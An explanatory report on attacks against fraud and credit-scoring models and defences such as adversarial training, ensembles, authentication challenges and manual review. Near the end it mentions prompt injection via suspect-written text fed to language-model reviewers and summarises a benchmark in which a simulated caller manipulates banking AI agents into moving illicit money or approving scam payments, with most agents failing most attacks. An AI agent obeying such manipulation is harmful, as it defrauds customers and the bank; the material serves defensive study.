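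A borrower who takes out $10,000 for 36 months at 1% a month pays $332.14 a month. If an unconstrained attack lowers the loan to $9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the lender's software can reject the record at once, because the instalment should be $315.54. The feasible attack repairs this mismatch by recalculating the instalment after each step.

The table gives the results for the undefended neural network, averaged over three runs. An attack counts as working if it changes the model's decision without breaking any of the dataset's rules. The card payments dataset has no such rules, because most of its features are anonymised mixtures.

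| Data | Average precision, no attack | Average precision, unconstrained attack | Working attacks after filtering | Working attacks, kept feasible | Working attacks, kept feasible with locked fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0 | – | – |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

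A lender that relied on filtering would find 3.7 working attacks and conclude that its model was safe, while an attacker who respected the rules from the start would find 2,832.3. These counts include any changed decision, so some are good loans that the model now rejects, not bad loans that it accepts. The attacks still damaged the loan model. Its average precision was 0.105, whereas a random ranking would score about 0.20 because a fifth of the borrowers defaulted. A score of 0.105 is close to the lowest possible and means that the model ranked almost every bad loan as safer than the good ones.

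Locking fields had opposite effects on the loans and the online payments. On the loans, it raised the number of working attacks, probably because the attack no longer wasted attempts on fields where a change would break another rule. On the online payments, it cut the number from 93.7 to 4.3, and average precision under attack recovered to 0.412. That model relied mostly on information the attacker couldn't change.

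The test has several weaknesses. To save computing time, the researchers used a random tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample. For the card payments, this leaves about 5,700 test payments, roughly ten of them fraudulent, so a single fraud changes recall by about ten percentage points. The split also ignores dates, so a model can learn from a fraud in December and then score a payment from November. The attacker's budget is in standard deviations, not money, so the results don't show what an attack would cost or earn.

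The evidence on tree models, which many firms use, is weaker still. XGBoost has no gradient to follow, so the researchers attacked it with methods that need only the model's scores or decisions, and they ran these only in the unconstrained and filtered versions. On the online payments, the neural network resisted the unconstrained attack best and XGBoost worst, but filtering reversed the order. Neither ranking shows which model would do best against a realistic attacker. The second mostly reflects which model is better on ordinary payments, because the network's filtered score of 0.432 is almost the same as its score without any attack.

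### What other published tests check

Many tests are run without checking whether the attack is possible at all. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on the same European card payments. A one-step gradient attack lowered its recall from 92% to 56%. The researchers then tested a random forest on the 36 disguised frauds that had evaded this model, and 34 (94%) evaded the forest too.

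No thief could have submitted these payments. In Fok and colleagues' printed example, the attack lowers the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and shifts the time by 2.2 seconds, which a thief could easily do. But it also shifts each of the 28 anonymised mixtures by 2.2, and a thief has no way to set those. The 94% figure also leaves out the attempts that failed on the first model. The attack began with roughly 90 frauds, and only about 40% of them fooled that model and were worth trying on the forest.

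The attack did not alter genuine payments, so precision fell from 17% to 11% only because the model caught fewer frauds. Even before the attack, the model flagged almost five genuine payments for every fraud it caught. At the headphone shop's costs, a firm would lose about $146 on good customers to save $95. A firm can therefore learn little from the experiment about a detector it could afford to run.

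*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on models for tabular data, five of them about finance. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeded, and 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible. Only 13 covered all three parts of feasibility: which fields an attacker can change, which values are valid, and how the fields depend on one another. Fifteen tested whether attacks built against one model also worked on others.

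Of the 53 studies, 19 tried their attack on a defended model, and 15 of those used a single defence. Most new attacks are therefore published without evidence of whether a known defence would stop them. The review excluded papers mainly about defences, so these counts do not show how often researchers test defences in general. One study measured success by the money the bank lost.

### Adversarial training for tree models

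The Taobao team's detector was a neural network, so the team could use gradients to disguise its training examples quickly. Tree models need another method, and *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes one developed at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The method changes only the raw fields of a payment, then calculates how each change would affect the aggregated features.

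Some of these updates are exact. If a card's total for the last hour is $1,200, including the current $100 payment, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. If the thief switches to a different stolen card, the count of recent payments on the card resets to one.

Changes in time are harder, because moving a payment by three hours changes which earlier payments fall within the previous 24 hours. Recalculating the features from the full history for each trial would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate them. For features based on many payments, such as a large shop's monthly number of payments, they use the average value for the new hour. For features based on few, such as one card's recent payments, they train a separate model to predict the new value. They drop the features they cannot estimate well, with no significant loss in detection.

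The attacker has a budget of up to 100 points. After interviewing fraud experts, the researchers assigned points to each change: 3 for a new internet connection, 4 for a new location, up to 18 for a different time, up to 26 for a different amount, 33 for replacing the card number and 49 for switching to an entirely different card. A budget of 30 therefore rules out a new card. The point values are illustrative, but they reflect a thief's real difficulties better than a distance measured in standard deviations.

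Training then goes through a loop:

1. The firm trains an ordinary model on past payments.
2. It takes 5% of the frauds in the training data and searches for the affordable changes that lower each one's score most.
3. It replaces these frauds with their altered versions, still labelled as fraud, and adds trees to the model to correct its mistakes on them.
4. It attacks every fraud in a separate validation set and measures how well the updated model does.
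5. It returns to step 2 until the results stop improving.

The loop is necessary because changes that fooled the original model may not fool the updated one. It suits models like XGBoost because the firm can add trees to an existing model instead of training a new one.

Melo and colleagues tested the method on about 34 million online card payments. Unlike *FraudBench*, they split the data by time, training on the first ten weeks and testing on the last six. They measured recall averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42 without an attack.

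Hardening lowered that score by 4% to 7%, to about 0.39 or 0.40, but it prevented drops of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, in which the attacker could switch cards, the ordinary model did little better than guessing, while the hardened models still worked.

Training on stronger attacks did not always give a stronger model. Against small changes, a model trained with a budget of 30 did better than models trained with larger budgets. Before training, a firm therefore has to judge how large a change its attackers can make.

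The 1% limit on false positives is also generous. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the ordinary model, which has a recall of 58% at that limit, would flag about 17 genuine payments for each fraud it catches. The headphone shop would have to keep its false-positive rate in the lowest quarter of the range, and an average over the whole range doesn't show how much hardening would worsen detection there.

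### Training for one attack and meeting another

Adversarial training teaches a model to recognise particular attacks, so the choice of training attack matters. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three kinds of model using Lending Club data, with attacks that could change only the fields an applicant controls. Adversarial training sharply improved resistance to the attack used in training and carried over well to similar gradient attacks, but it helped much less against random corruption of the data.

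Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that testing a model against a single attack overstates how well it would resist real ones.

This affects how to read *FraudBench*'s comparison of defences. The table gives average precision under attack. For all the data except the card payments, the attack was feasible and could change only unlocked fields.

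| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on three of the four datasets. On the loan data, the hardened network scored slightly higher under attack than the ordinary one did without an attack (0.316 compared with 0.308). But the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of gradient attack, with changes of the same size, so a fraudster who used a different method might do better.

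The gain was also very uneven. Average precision tripled on the loans but rose by only about 10% on the online payments, where locked fields already provided most of the protection. A firm with similarly protective locked fields has much less to gain from hardening, but it still faces the full increase in training time and false positives.

### Safer inputs, ensembles and clipping

A firm can rely on inputs that are hard to manipulate instead of training its model to recognise manipulated ones. Zaytsev, Natekin and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, measured the drawback of doing so. They ran a competition in which 58 participants attacked a bank's model and 42 built defences. The model used a year of a customer's card transactions to predict whether that customer would default on a loan. Attackers could alter up to ten of each customer's transactions, or about 3%.

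The organisers measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good customer. Random guessing scores 0.5. A tree model using all the data scored 0.74 on one half of the test data and 0.73 on the other. A version using only data an attacker could not change scored 0.69 and 0.63, losing 22% of the full model's advantage over guessing on the first half and 43% on the second. Feedzai's hardened models lost far less, 4% to 7%, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

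Most teams would not accept that loss. The winning defence combined two models that used all the data, with a quarter of the total weight, and three that used only safe inputs, with the other three-quarters. The table compares it with simpler models on the first half of the test data. The columns on the right show results under attacks calculated on the single neural network and on the single tree model.

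| Model | No attack | Attack calculated on the network | Attack calculated on the tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Average of ten runs of the network | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Single tree model | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Two tree models | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Five tree models, three with safe inputs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Tree ensemble with a filter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

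Zaytsev and colleagues found that an attack did great damage to the model it was designed for but very little to a model of another type. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok and colleagues found that almost every successful attack transferred to other models, probably because they changed every input by a large amount, whereas Zaytsev and colleagues allowed ten altered transactions out of at least 300.

An ensemble protects a firm only if its members have different weaknesses. Adding a second tree model barely helped against the attack on the first, because the ensemble still contained the model under attack. Adding models with safe inputs helped more, but not enough to make the predictions useful. In *FraudBench*, a combination of three models scored 0.030 on the online payments under attack, slightly worse than a random ranking.

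The competitors ran the network ten times and averaged the results, each time giving it a random 90% of the customer's transactions in random order. This made an altered transaction's influence less consistent. Shuffling worked because the order of purchases mattered little for predicting default. It would be riskier for a fraud detector, since a burst of ten payments in an hour is one of the clearest signs of a stolen card.

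The most effective addition was the filter, a separate model that looks for altered transactions and removes them before the main model makes its prediction. The competitors trained it on examples of several attacks, so it might miss a new kind. A payment firm could use such a filter to clean a customer's transaction history, but it can't discard the payment it has to decide on.

*FraudBench* also tested clipping, which pulls values more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before they reach the model. If payments average $70 with a standard deviation of $150, clipping changes a $2,000 payment to $520. Clipping did not help on any of the four datasets, and on the simulated payments it lowered average precision under attack from 0.501 to 0.326. The attack moved each input by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely relied on extreme values. Clipping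 probably removed useful evidence, since an unusually large amount can signal fraud.

Zaytsev and colleagues consider secrecy the strongest defence. When the ten best attackers faced the ten best defences without access to the models, the more successful attacks lowered ROC AUC by only about 0.05 on average. With full access, participants needed about two weeks to break a model completely. A bank that suspects a leak therefore has little time to replace its detector. Secrecy offers less protection where an attacker can build a good surrogate, as the Milan group's black-box attacker did with older data from the same bank.

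### When hardening pays

Whether a firm should harden its detector depends on how often it expects an attack. The headphone shop in the earlier example handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its ordinary model normally catches 80% of frauds, but only 40% when attackers adapt to it. A hardened model catches 75% in both cases. (These rates are invented.) The shop loses $95 on each fraud it accepts and $30 on each good customer it blocks.

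If the hardened model also raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, the extra blocked customers cost the shop $29,970, as in the earlier example. When there is no attack, the model also misses 50 more frauds, which cost $4,750, so the shop loses $34,720 in total by hardening. During an attack, the model catches 350 more frauds, worth $33,250, so the shop gains only $3,280 after subtracting the cost of the blocked customers.

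Let q be the probability of an attack. Hardening pays when

q × 3,280 > (1 − q) × 34,720, or equivalently q > 34,720 / 38,000 = 91%.

The shop should harden its model only if it is under attack almost constantly. A rise in false positives of just 0.02 points, or about 200 customers, changes the result greatly. The table also includes the bank from the earlier examples, which loses $1,000 on each missed fraud and $10 on each blocked customer.

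| | Shop, +0.1 points | Shop, +0.02 points | Bank, +0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of hardening in quiet times | −$34,720 | −$10,744 | −$59,990 |
| Result of hardening under attack | +$3,280 | +$27,256 | +$340,010 |
| Hardening pays if an attack is more likely than | 91% | 28% | 15% |

For the shop, the extra false positives matter more than the lost recall. If hardening added no false positives, it would pay off at any probability above 12.5%. For the bank, the extra false positives make little difference, because blocking a customer costs it so little.

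The calculation assumes that an attack does not change the number of frauds. If successful attacks attracted more thieves and frauds tripled to 3,000, the shop's threshold at 0.1 points would fall from 91% to 33%. A firm whose weaknesses become known quickly therefore has a stronger reason to harden its model in advance.

A firm can also raise the hardened model's threshold to keep the false-positive rate fixed. The only loss from hardening is then more missed fraud, so the cost of a blocked customer drops out of the calculation. Feedzai's measure works roughly this way. If a hardened model loses 7% of its performance without an attack and nothing more under an attack that reduces the ordinary model's performance by 30%, hardening is worthwhile when the probability of attack exceeds 7 / 30, or 23%. With a 4% loss, the figure is 13%. The real break-even probabilities would be higher, because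 the hardened model also loses some performance under attack.

The shop can also keep a hardened model ready and switch to it when an attack begins. If it handles a million payments a week and attackers are active for ten weeks a year, using the hardened model all year loses about $179,000, even at 0.02 points. If the shop needs four weeks to notice the attack and uses the hardened model for the other six, it gains about $164,000. But if it relies mainly on chargebacks for warning, it would switch too late against an attack that lasts a month.

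### Costs that published tests leave out

A firm could not do this calculation with most published tests. *FraudBench* and the competition report how well a model ranks cases, not how many genuine customers it would block at the threshold a firm uses. A small loss in average precision, like the one at Taobao, could hide a costly increase in false positives at that threshold. The Milan poisoning study is more useful because it reports how much false positives rose.

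*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) is unusual in estimating the financial effect of an attack. Small changes to credit applications lowered a neural network's ROC AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the expected loss on the loans by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default times the amount owed times the share of that amount the lender would lose. If the probability comes from the model under attack, as the formula suggests, the measure can mislead, because a bad borrower who fooled the model into predicting a low risk would lower the expected loss while raising the lender's real loss.

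Tests also seldom report response time. Feedzai's method adds trees to a model, which should delay each decision only slightly. Averaging ten runs takes ten times as long as one run, unless the firm pays for enough computers to perform them all at once.

A firm has to prepare attacks again each time it retrains its model, so a firm that retrains every week has to repeat Feedzai's loop every week. If Feedzai's payments were spread evenly over the 20 weeks, step 2 of the loop would disguise about 10,000 frauds in each round, and step 4 would attack about 80,000 more to check the result. The search took four times as long when it could change the time of a payment.

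Hardening is a particular problem for urgent updates. When Stripe faced its surge of card testing, it wanted to launch an improved model within an hour. A firm that can't finish the hardening loop in that time must either release an unhardened model or keep the old one while the attack continues. None of these tests measures how long a hardened model keeps its advantage as fraud changes. Melo and colleagues suggest testing a hardened model on data from before and after a real change in attackers' behaviour, which would help to measure this.

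### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness, to have protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool them. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, so this requirement does not apply to an ordinary fraud detector under that category.

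In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the draft applies the exception for fraud detection only where that is the system's main intended purpose. The draft does not extend it to money-laundering checks, though most of these fall outside the category anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness.

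A shop that lets customers pay later might use one model to judge both whether a buyer has stolen someone's identity and whether a genuine buyer will pay. The law firm William Fry explains that if one function of a broad-purpose system is high-risk, the whole system counts as high-risk. The shop's fraud checks could therefore also have to meet the robustness requirements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

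Firms in this position have gained time. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

Payment law applies more directly to fraud detectors. EU rules on customer authentication require banks and payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud, taking into account at least the amount, known fraud patterns and signs of malware. Firms must also test their security measures periodically. If a firm skips authentication for payments it considers low-risk, auditors must examine its method, its model and its reported fraud rates at least once a year.

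In the US, supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, told banks to have each model challenged by people independent of its developers, and to check how it behaved over a range of inputs. Neither this guidance nor the EU payment rules set a minimum share of disguised frauds that a detector must catch. A bank could pass an audit based on last year's fraud rates with a model that no one had ever attacked. DORA's simulated attacks on live systems could reveal such a model's weaknesses, but the law does not require testers to try to fool the fraud detector.

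## Challenges, manual review and limits on feedback

A firm that can't afford a hardened model can still change how it uses its existing scores, by asking a suspicious customer for proof, sending the case to a human reviewer, or revealing less about its decisions.

### A third option between accepting and refusing

Airbnb's 2018 blog post *Fighting Financial Fraud with Targeted Friction* describes how the company used challenges. Targeted friction means adding an extra step for the customer only when a payment looks risky. Alexeenko's *Detecting Risk in Real Time* (2023), an account of fraud work at Airbnb and Stripe, explains that the aim is to keep down the sum of fraud losses, losses from annoyed customers, and the cost of staff and data.

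The headphone shop loses $30 when it turns away a good customer and $95 when it accepts a fraud. Suppose it can send the customer a one-time code, and that 5% of good customers give up at this step while 90% of thieves fail it. If p is the probability that an order is fraudulent, the expected cost of a challenge is

(1 − p) × 5% × $30 + p × 10% × $95 = (1 − p) × $1.50 + p × $9.50.

The table compares this with the other two options. The last column shows the cost if thieves learn to pass the challenge half the time.

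| Probability of fraud | Accept | Refuse | Challenge | Challenge that half of thieves pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.95 | $29.70 | $1.58 | $1.96 |
| 5% | $4.75 | $28.50 | $1.90 | $3.80 |
| 24% | $22.80 | $22.80 | $3.42 | $12.54 |
| 50% | $47.50 | $15.00 | $5.50 | $24.50 |
| 80% | $76.00 | $6.00 | $7.90 | $38.30 |

Challenging an order is the cheapest choice when its probability of fraud is between about 1.7% and 75%. Once thieves pass the challenge half the time, that range shrinks to about 3.1% to 37.5%. This also hurts good customers, because the shop now refuses orders with a 40% or 60% chance of fraud that it used to challenge.

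A challenge is worth using on some orders if it stops a larger share of thieves than of good customers. If more good customers give up, the main effect is to raise the bottom of the range of fraud probabilities in which a challenge is the best choice. With one in six giving up, the range would be about 5.5% to 72%. If a passed 3D Secure check also moves the loss to the bank and leaves the shop with only $5 of paperwork, the top of the original range rises to about 98%, so the shop should rarely refuse an order outright.

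Targeting matters because most customers are honest. Suppose the riskiest 1% of a million payments contains 800 of the 1,000 frauds.

| Policy | Good customers lost | Frauds stopped | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the riskiest 1% | 9,200 | 800 | −$200,000 |
| Challenge the riskiest 1% | 460 | 720 | +$54,600 |
| Challenge every payment | 49,950 | 900 | −$1,413,000 |

Airbnb still favours this approach. Roberta Del Monte Radford of its payment risk team would reserve friction for the 1% of traffic that has proved risky (quoted in Krauss, 2026, *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*).

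### Newer trials of selective challenges

In January 2025, the e-commerce company Shopify tested a model that chooses which card payments to send through 3D Secure. The payment success rate rose by 0.26 percentage points, and the fraud chargeback rate fell from 0.41% to 0.33%. Shopify then introduced the model for every shop that uses its payment service.

Shopify estimates that in 2024 the model would have added $471 million in payments and saved $62 million in chargeback costs. If both percentages referred to the value of the same payments, the saving would be about $145 million, so the two figures probably have different bases. Shopify also doesn't say what happened to risky payments in the comparison group. If shops refused many of them, even a crude challenge would have let more payments succeed.

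Stripe got a much worse result in the United States. *The truth about 3DS and conversion* (Batra and Blujdea, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Stripe requested 3D Secure for selected businesses' payments. Most cardholders saw no extra step because their banks approved the request in the background, but the share of completed payments fell from 87% to 82%. American shops seldom request 3D Secure, so many banks took the request as a sign of fraud and declined more payments.

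Banks have more reason to make challenges easy where the law requires them. In France, 80% of challenges use a fingerprint, a face scan or something similar, and only 6% use a one-time code. In the US, more than half use a code sent by text message. Japan made 3D Secure mandatory in April 2025, and about 93% of the payments sent through it still succeed. In *The conversion paradox*, Batra and Blujdea gave early figures showing that disputes there fell by more than 30%. In a later talk, they reported a fall of more than 50%.

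The cost of a challenge therefore depends heavily on the customer's bank, which the shop doesn't choose. Stripe's software predicts how each bank will respond and calculates the expected profit of 20 possible routes for a payment, including several kinds of 3D Secure and no 3D Secure. This is the same calculation as the headphone shop's, with more options. Stripe, which sells the software, reports these results without enough detail for outsiders to check them.

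Companies also supply most of the available figures on customers who give up. According to Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026), about one in six European customers whom shops had identified as trustworthy fail or abandon a 3D Secure challenge. In Germany and Austria, the figure is nearly one in four. Shops may overlook the loss because they record it as an abandoned shopping basket rather than a failed payment. Forter sells a way to avoid unnecessary challenges, so it benefits from a high figure.

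Broadcom (2026), which runs a large authentication network, reports an overall success rate of 89.5% for February 2026. It approved 58.4% of transactions without a challenge. If all of those count as successes, about a quarter of the rest failed. Those failures were caused by thieves, technical faults and customers who lost patience, so the figure neither confirms nor contradicts Forter's estimate.

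### Fraud rates under strong authentication

Europe's regulators have better data on fraud. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares payments with and without strong customer authentication, the EU's two-factor check. For card payments within the European Economic Area in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without the check. For payments to recipients outside the area, it was three times as high by value.

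Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among authenticated payments. The EBA and ECB explain that banks skip authentication mostly for safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts. The card figures also compare different kinds of payment, so they can't show exactly how much fraud authentication prevented.

French data separate the routes more finely. OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from the French observatory for payment security, gives fraud rates for domestic online card payments:

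| Route | Fraud as a share of payment value, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 3D Secure with strong authentication | 0.06% |
| 3D Secure, exempted from strong authentication | 0.03% |
| Neither 3D Secure nor strong authentication | 0.13% |

The exempted payments had half the fraud rate of the authenticated ones, which suggests that firms were choosing the right customers to exempt. The payments with neither protection include subscriptions and other charges that a shop starts itself, when no customer is present to answer a challenge.

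France also reduced fraud by moving a challenge earlier, to when someone adds a card to a phone. Banks now consistently require strong authentication at that step, and the fraud rate on mobile payments in shops fell by 43% in 2025. A thief with stolen card details has to pass the check before making any payment, while an honest customer does it once per phone and then pays without extra steps.

### Customers who approve the thief's payment

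A challenge confirms who is approving a payment, so criminals now persuade the real customer to approve it. In a common scam, the criminal phones a customer, claims to work for the bank's fraud team and says that a thief is emptying the account. The customer then confirms a payment in the banking app, believing that this will cancel it.

This kind of manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in the European Economic Area in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Customers bear about 85% of transfer fraud losses, mainly because of such scams, according to EBA (2025). In France, OSMP puts manipulation fraud at €516 million in 2025, up 34% in a year and almost double the 2021 figure. Its share of all payment fraud has risen from 22% in 2021 to about 42%.

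The French figure is approximate because OSMP adds up all fraud on strongly authenticated card payments and on transfers from online banking, including fraud by thieves who got past the check without the customer's help. The rise in 2025 came entirely from transfers.

OSMP says criminals turned to manipulation because stronger security blocked other methods. Fraud totals for 2025 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Fraud on remote card payments fell by €46 million and cheque fraud by €43 million, while transfer fraud rose by €130 million.

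A customer who has been manipulated into making a payment passes a one-time code or a face scan as easily as any other customer, so the challenge no longer stops a larger share of frauds than of genuine payments. The bank needs a check that reveals the deception. Some French banking apps detect whether the customer is on a phone call while approving a payment. OSMP also recommends looking for risky sequences, such as a customer who closes a savings account, adds a new recipient, raises the transfer limit and then sends an unusual amount.

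Many honest people approve payments while on the phone, so a call alone is weak evidence. A call combined with such a sequence could justify a pause of several hours, giving the customer time to talk to someone other than the caller.

### Slowing an attacker's learning

Adyen's *2026 Fraud Report* (2026) describes fraud as automated playbooks that criminals continuously test and refine. A firm can make each test slower or less informative, but honest customers also rely on quick, clear answers.

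Under a rate limit, an attacker can still see the detector's answers but needs more time or more devices to collect them. The learning program that Lunghi and colleagues tested needed roughly 300 attempts to learn most of what it could about a neural network. At five attempts per device per hour, that would take 60 hours with one device, or one hour with 60 devices. Alexeenko recommends forcing fraudsters to keep replacing their devices, addresses and phone numbers until they go elsewhere. This helps the firm, but the fraud may move to a competitor.

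Rate limits can also block a customer who mistypes a card number several times, or students who share one internet connection. France limited the use of card payments by phone and post, including how many could be made in a given period. In 2025, these payments fell by 21% (roughly €3 billion, judging from OSMP's rounded figures), but fraud on them fell by only 7% (roughly €3 million), so the fraud rate rose. Many of the customers probably paid another way, so the shops didn't lose all those sales, but the limits still removed far more legitimate business than fraud.

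If a shop doesn't say why a payment failed, a thief may need more attempts to learn what its fraud detector refuses. Suppose 40% of a thief's cards no longer work, and the thief wants to know whether the detector refuses $500 orders. One approval shows that it doesn't, and one refusal marked "suspected fraud" shows that it does. But if the shop shows the same message for every failure, a refusal might only mean a dead card. A thief who starts out thinking both answers equally likely then needs four refusals in a row, on four different cards, to be 95% sure that the detector refuses such orders.

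The vague message also keeps honest customers from resolving the problem. Someone with an expired card doesn't learn that they need a new one, and someone the detector has wrongly suspected doesn't know there is a decision to challenge. Under the planned EU payment rules, banks would usually have to give specific reasons. To help honest customers while revealing less to thieves, a bank can show a general message on the shop's page and explain the refusal in its own app, which a thief with only the card number can't open. This doesn't work if the thief has taken over the account.

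Delayed action, such as cancelling an order before the parcel ships, temporarily hides the result from the attacker. Airbnb and Stripe could slow payouts to suspicious users instead of suspending them. An attacker who has to wait a day for each result can still send 100 test orders at once, but can't use the first result to improve the second order.

Delaying a transaction can prevent theft as well as limit what attackers learn. In 2025, French banks stopped 41% of fraudulent cheque deposits, worth €158 million, by blocking or postponing suspicious ones. But delays hurt people who need the money or goods. If a shop takes a day to cancel an order for a birthday present, the customer has less time to buy another than if the shop had refused the order immediately. Instant transfers and game credits can't be delayed this way.

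With randomness, the same order can succeed once and fail the next time. This would disrupt the simple search for a shop's secret limit described earlier, because one random refusal would send the search in the wrong direction, so the thief would have to repeat every step to check the result.

If the shop randomly refused 10% of the orders that have a 1% chance of fraud, it would lose an average of about $2.88 per order in that group, while challenging the same 10% would cost about 6 cents per order. Challenges would also help the shop learn a little about payments it normally accepts without question. But a thief who had already found a type of order the shop accepts would lose only about 9% of successes, so random challenges at this rate would do more to disrupt thieves' testing than to stop theft. Customers might also object if identical orders were treated differently, and staff would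 find the difference hard to explain.

All four measures need an appeals process. Alexeenko describes giving everyone whom the system challenged or restricted a way to appeal, because mistakes were inevitable. The number of reversed decisions partly measures the harm to good customers, but some people never complain, so Alexeenko advises firms to look for these "silent sufferers" separately.

### Manual review

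Human reviewers can investigate what is unclear from a fraud score, but firms have very few reviewers for the number of payments they handle. Alexeenko suggests reviewing about one transaction in 1,000. At that rate, if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, reviewers could examine every fraud only if the detector never sent them a genuine payment.

Airbnb and Stripe relied heavily on manual review at first, but the number of cases grew beyond what their staff could handle. Some fraud got through, and some good users waited so long for a decision that they left. Alexeenko advises accepting a permanent backlog and ranking the cases by probability, value and urgency. For example, a 5% chance of losing $1,000 should be reviewed before a 30% chance of losing $50.

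A flood of alerts delays reviews long after it ends. Suppose a team can review 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 900. Attackers send enough suspicious orders to raise this to 3,000 a day for three days, which leaves 6,000 cases unreviewed. Once volume returns to normal, the team can clear only 100 of these a day, so it needs 60 days to catch up. By then, most of the orders have shipped or customers have cancelled them.

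Grouping related cases helps more than adding staff. If the 6,000 orders came from 20 devices, reviewers might need to make only 20 decisions. For this reason, Alexeenko recommends tools that show similar accounts and duplicate text together. Attackers can respond by using more devices, but they then face the same expense that rate limits impose.

Rushed reviews also affect the next detector, because firms use reviewers' decisions as training labels. Firms can test how reliable these labels are by giving the same cases to two reviewers. If the reviewers often disagree, they need more information or better training, and the model is learning from unreliable labels.

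Language models might increase review capacity by collecting evidence and summarising cases, but there is little public evidence about the savings. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None gave a clear response time or dollar cost per decision, and few tested what an attacker could do to the system. This lack of testing matters when a model reads text written by a suspect, such as an explanation for a disputed order, because the text may contain instructions meant for the model. The survey covers little of banks' own card-fraud work, so firms may have better unpublished evidence.

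### When the shopper is an AI agent

Fraud detectors often treat automated behaviour as a warning sign. A program may go straight to a product, fill in the form instantly and place orders for many people from one internet address. AI agents that shop for honest customers can do all of these things.

Suppose a shop should refuse all automated orders when more than 24% of them are fraudulent. It receives 1,000 a week, of which 900 are fraudulent, so it refuses them all. Then honest customers' agents start placing another 5,000 orders a week, and the fraudulent share falls to 15%. If the shop still refuses all automated orders, it turns away 5,100 legitimate ones a week.

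A challenge would normally cost about $2.70 per order, compared with $14.25 for accepting the order. But Batra and Blujdea point out that 3D Secure assumes the cardholder is taking part in the purchase. If 60% of customers buying through agents are asleep or busy and don't respond in time, a challenge costs about $16.70 per order, and the shop loses less by accepting the orders, despite the fraud.

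Firms are trying to solve this in two ways. One is to let the customer give approval separately, for example in a banking app while the agent waits. 3D Secure has offered this for years as decoupled authentication, but few purchases needed it. The other way is to get approval in advance. Batra and Blujdea report that most card networks are building passkey-based programmes for agents. Passkeys are cryptographic keys that customers unlock on their devices with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

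The networks also need to tell shops which agents to trust. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, approved agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key, and shops check the signature against a public list of keys. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and gives them payment tokens, which replace the card number and are tied to a particular agent. Stripe has its own tokens for agents, which Krauss says can carry Stripe's estimates of the risk that a card is stolen or that someone is testing it.

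A valid signature shows which agent sent an order and that nobody altered the signed details, but not that the person instructing the agent is honest. A thief who takes over a customer's account with a trusted shopping service could send orders that carry a genuine signature. The shop would then depend on the service to notice the takeover.

### When the bank's own agent is the target

Banks are also beginning to use AI agents to serve customers, which gives fraudsters a new target. Pai and Xian (2026) built a test of such agents called *FraudBench*, which is unrelated to the test of fraud models with the same name described earlier. An AI agent works for an invented bank with 125 customers. It has 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools, including ones that move money, change contact details and reset PINs. A second language model plays a caller trying to commit fraud.

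The researchers ran four agents through 107 scenarios. The table shows how many attacks each withstood, for some of the categories and overall.

| Type of attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving illicit money through accounts | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Getting a deceived customer's payment approved | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
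| False claims by the bank's own customers | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
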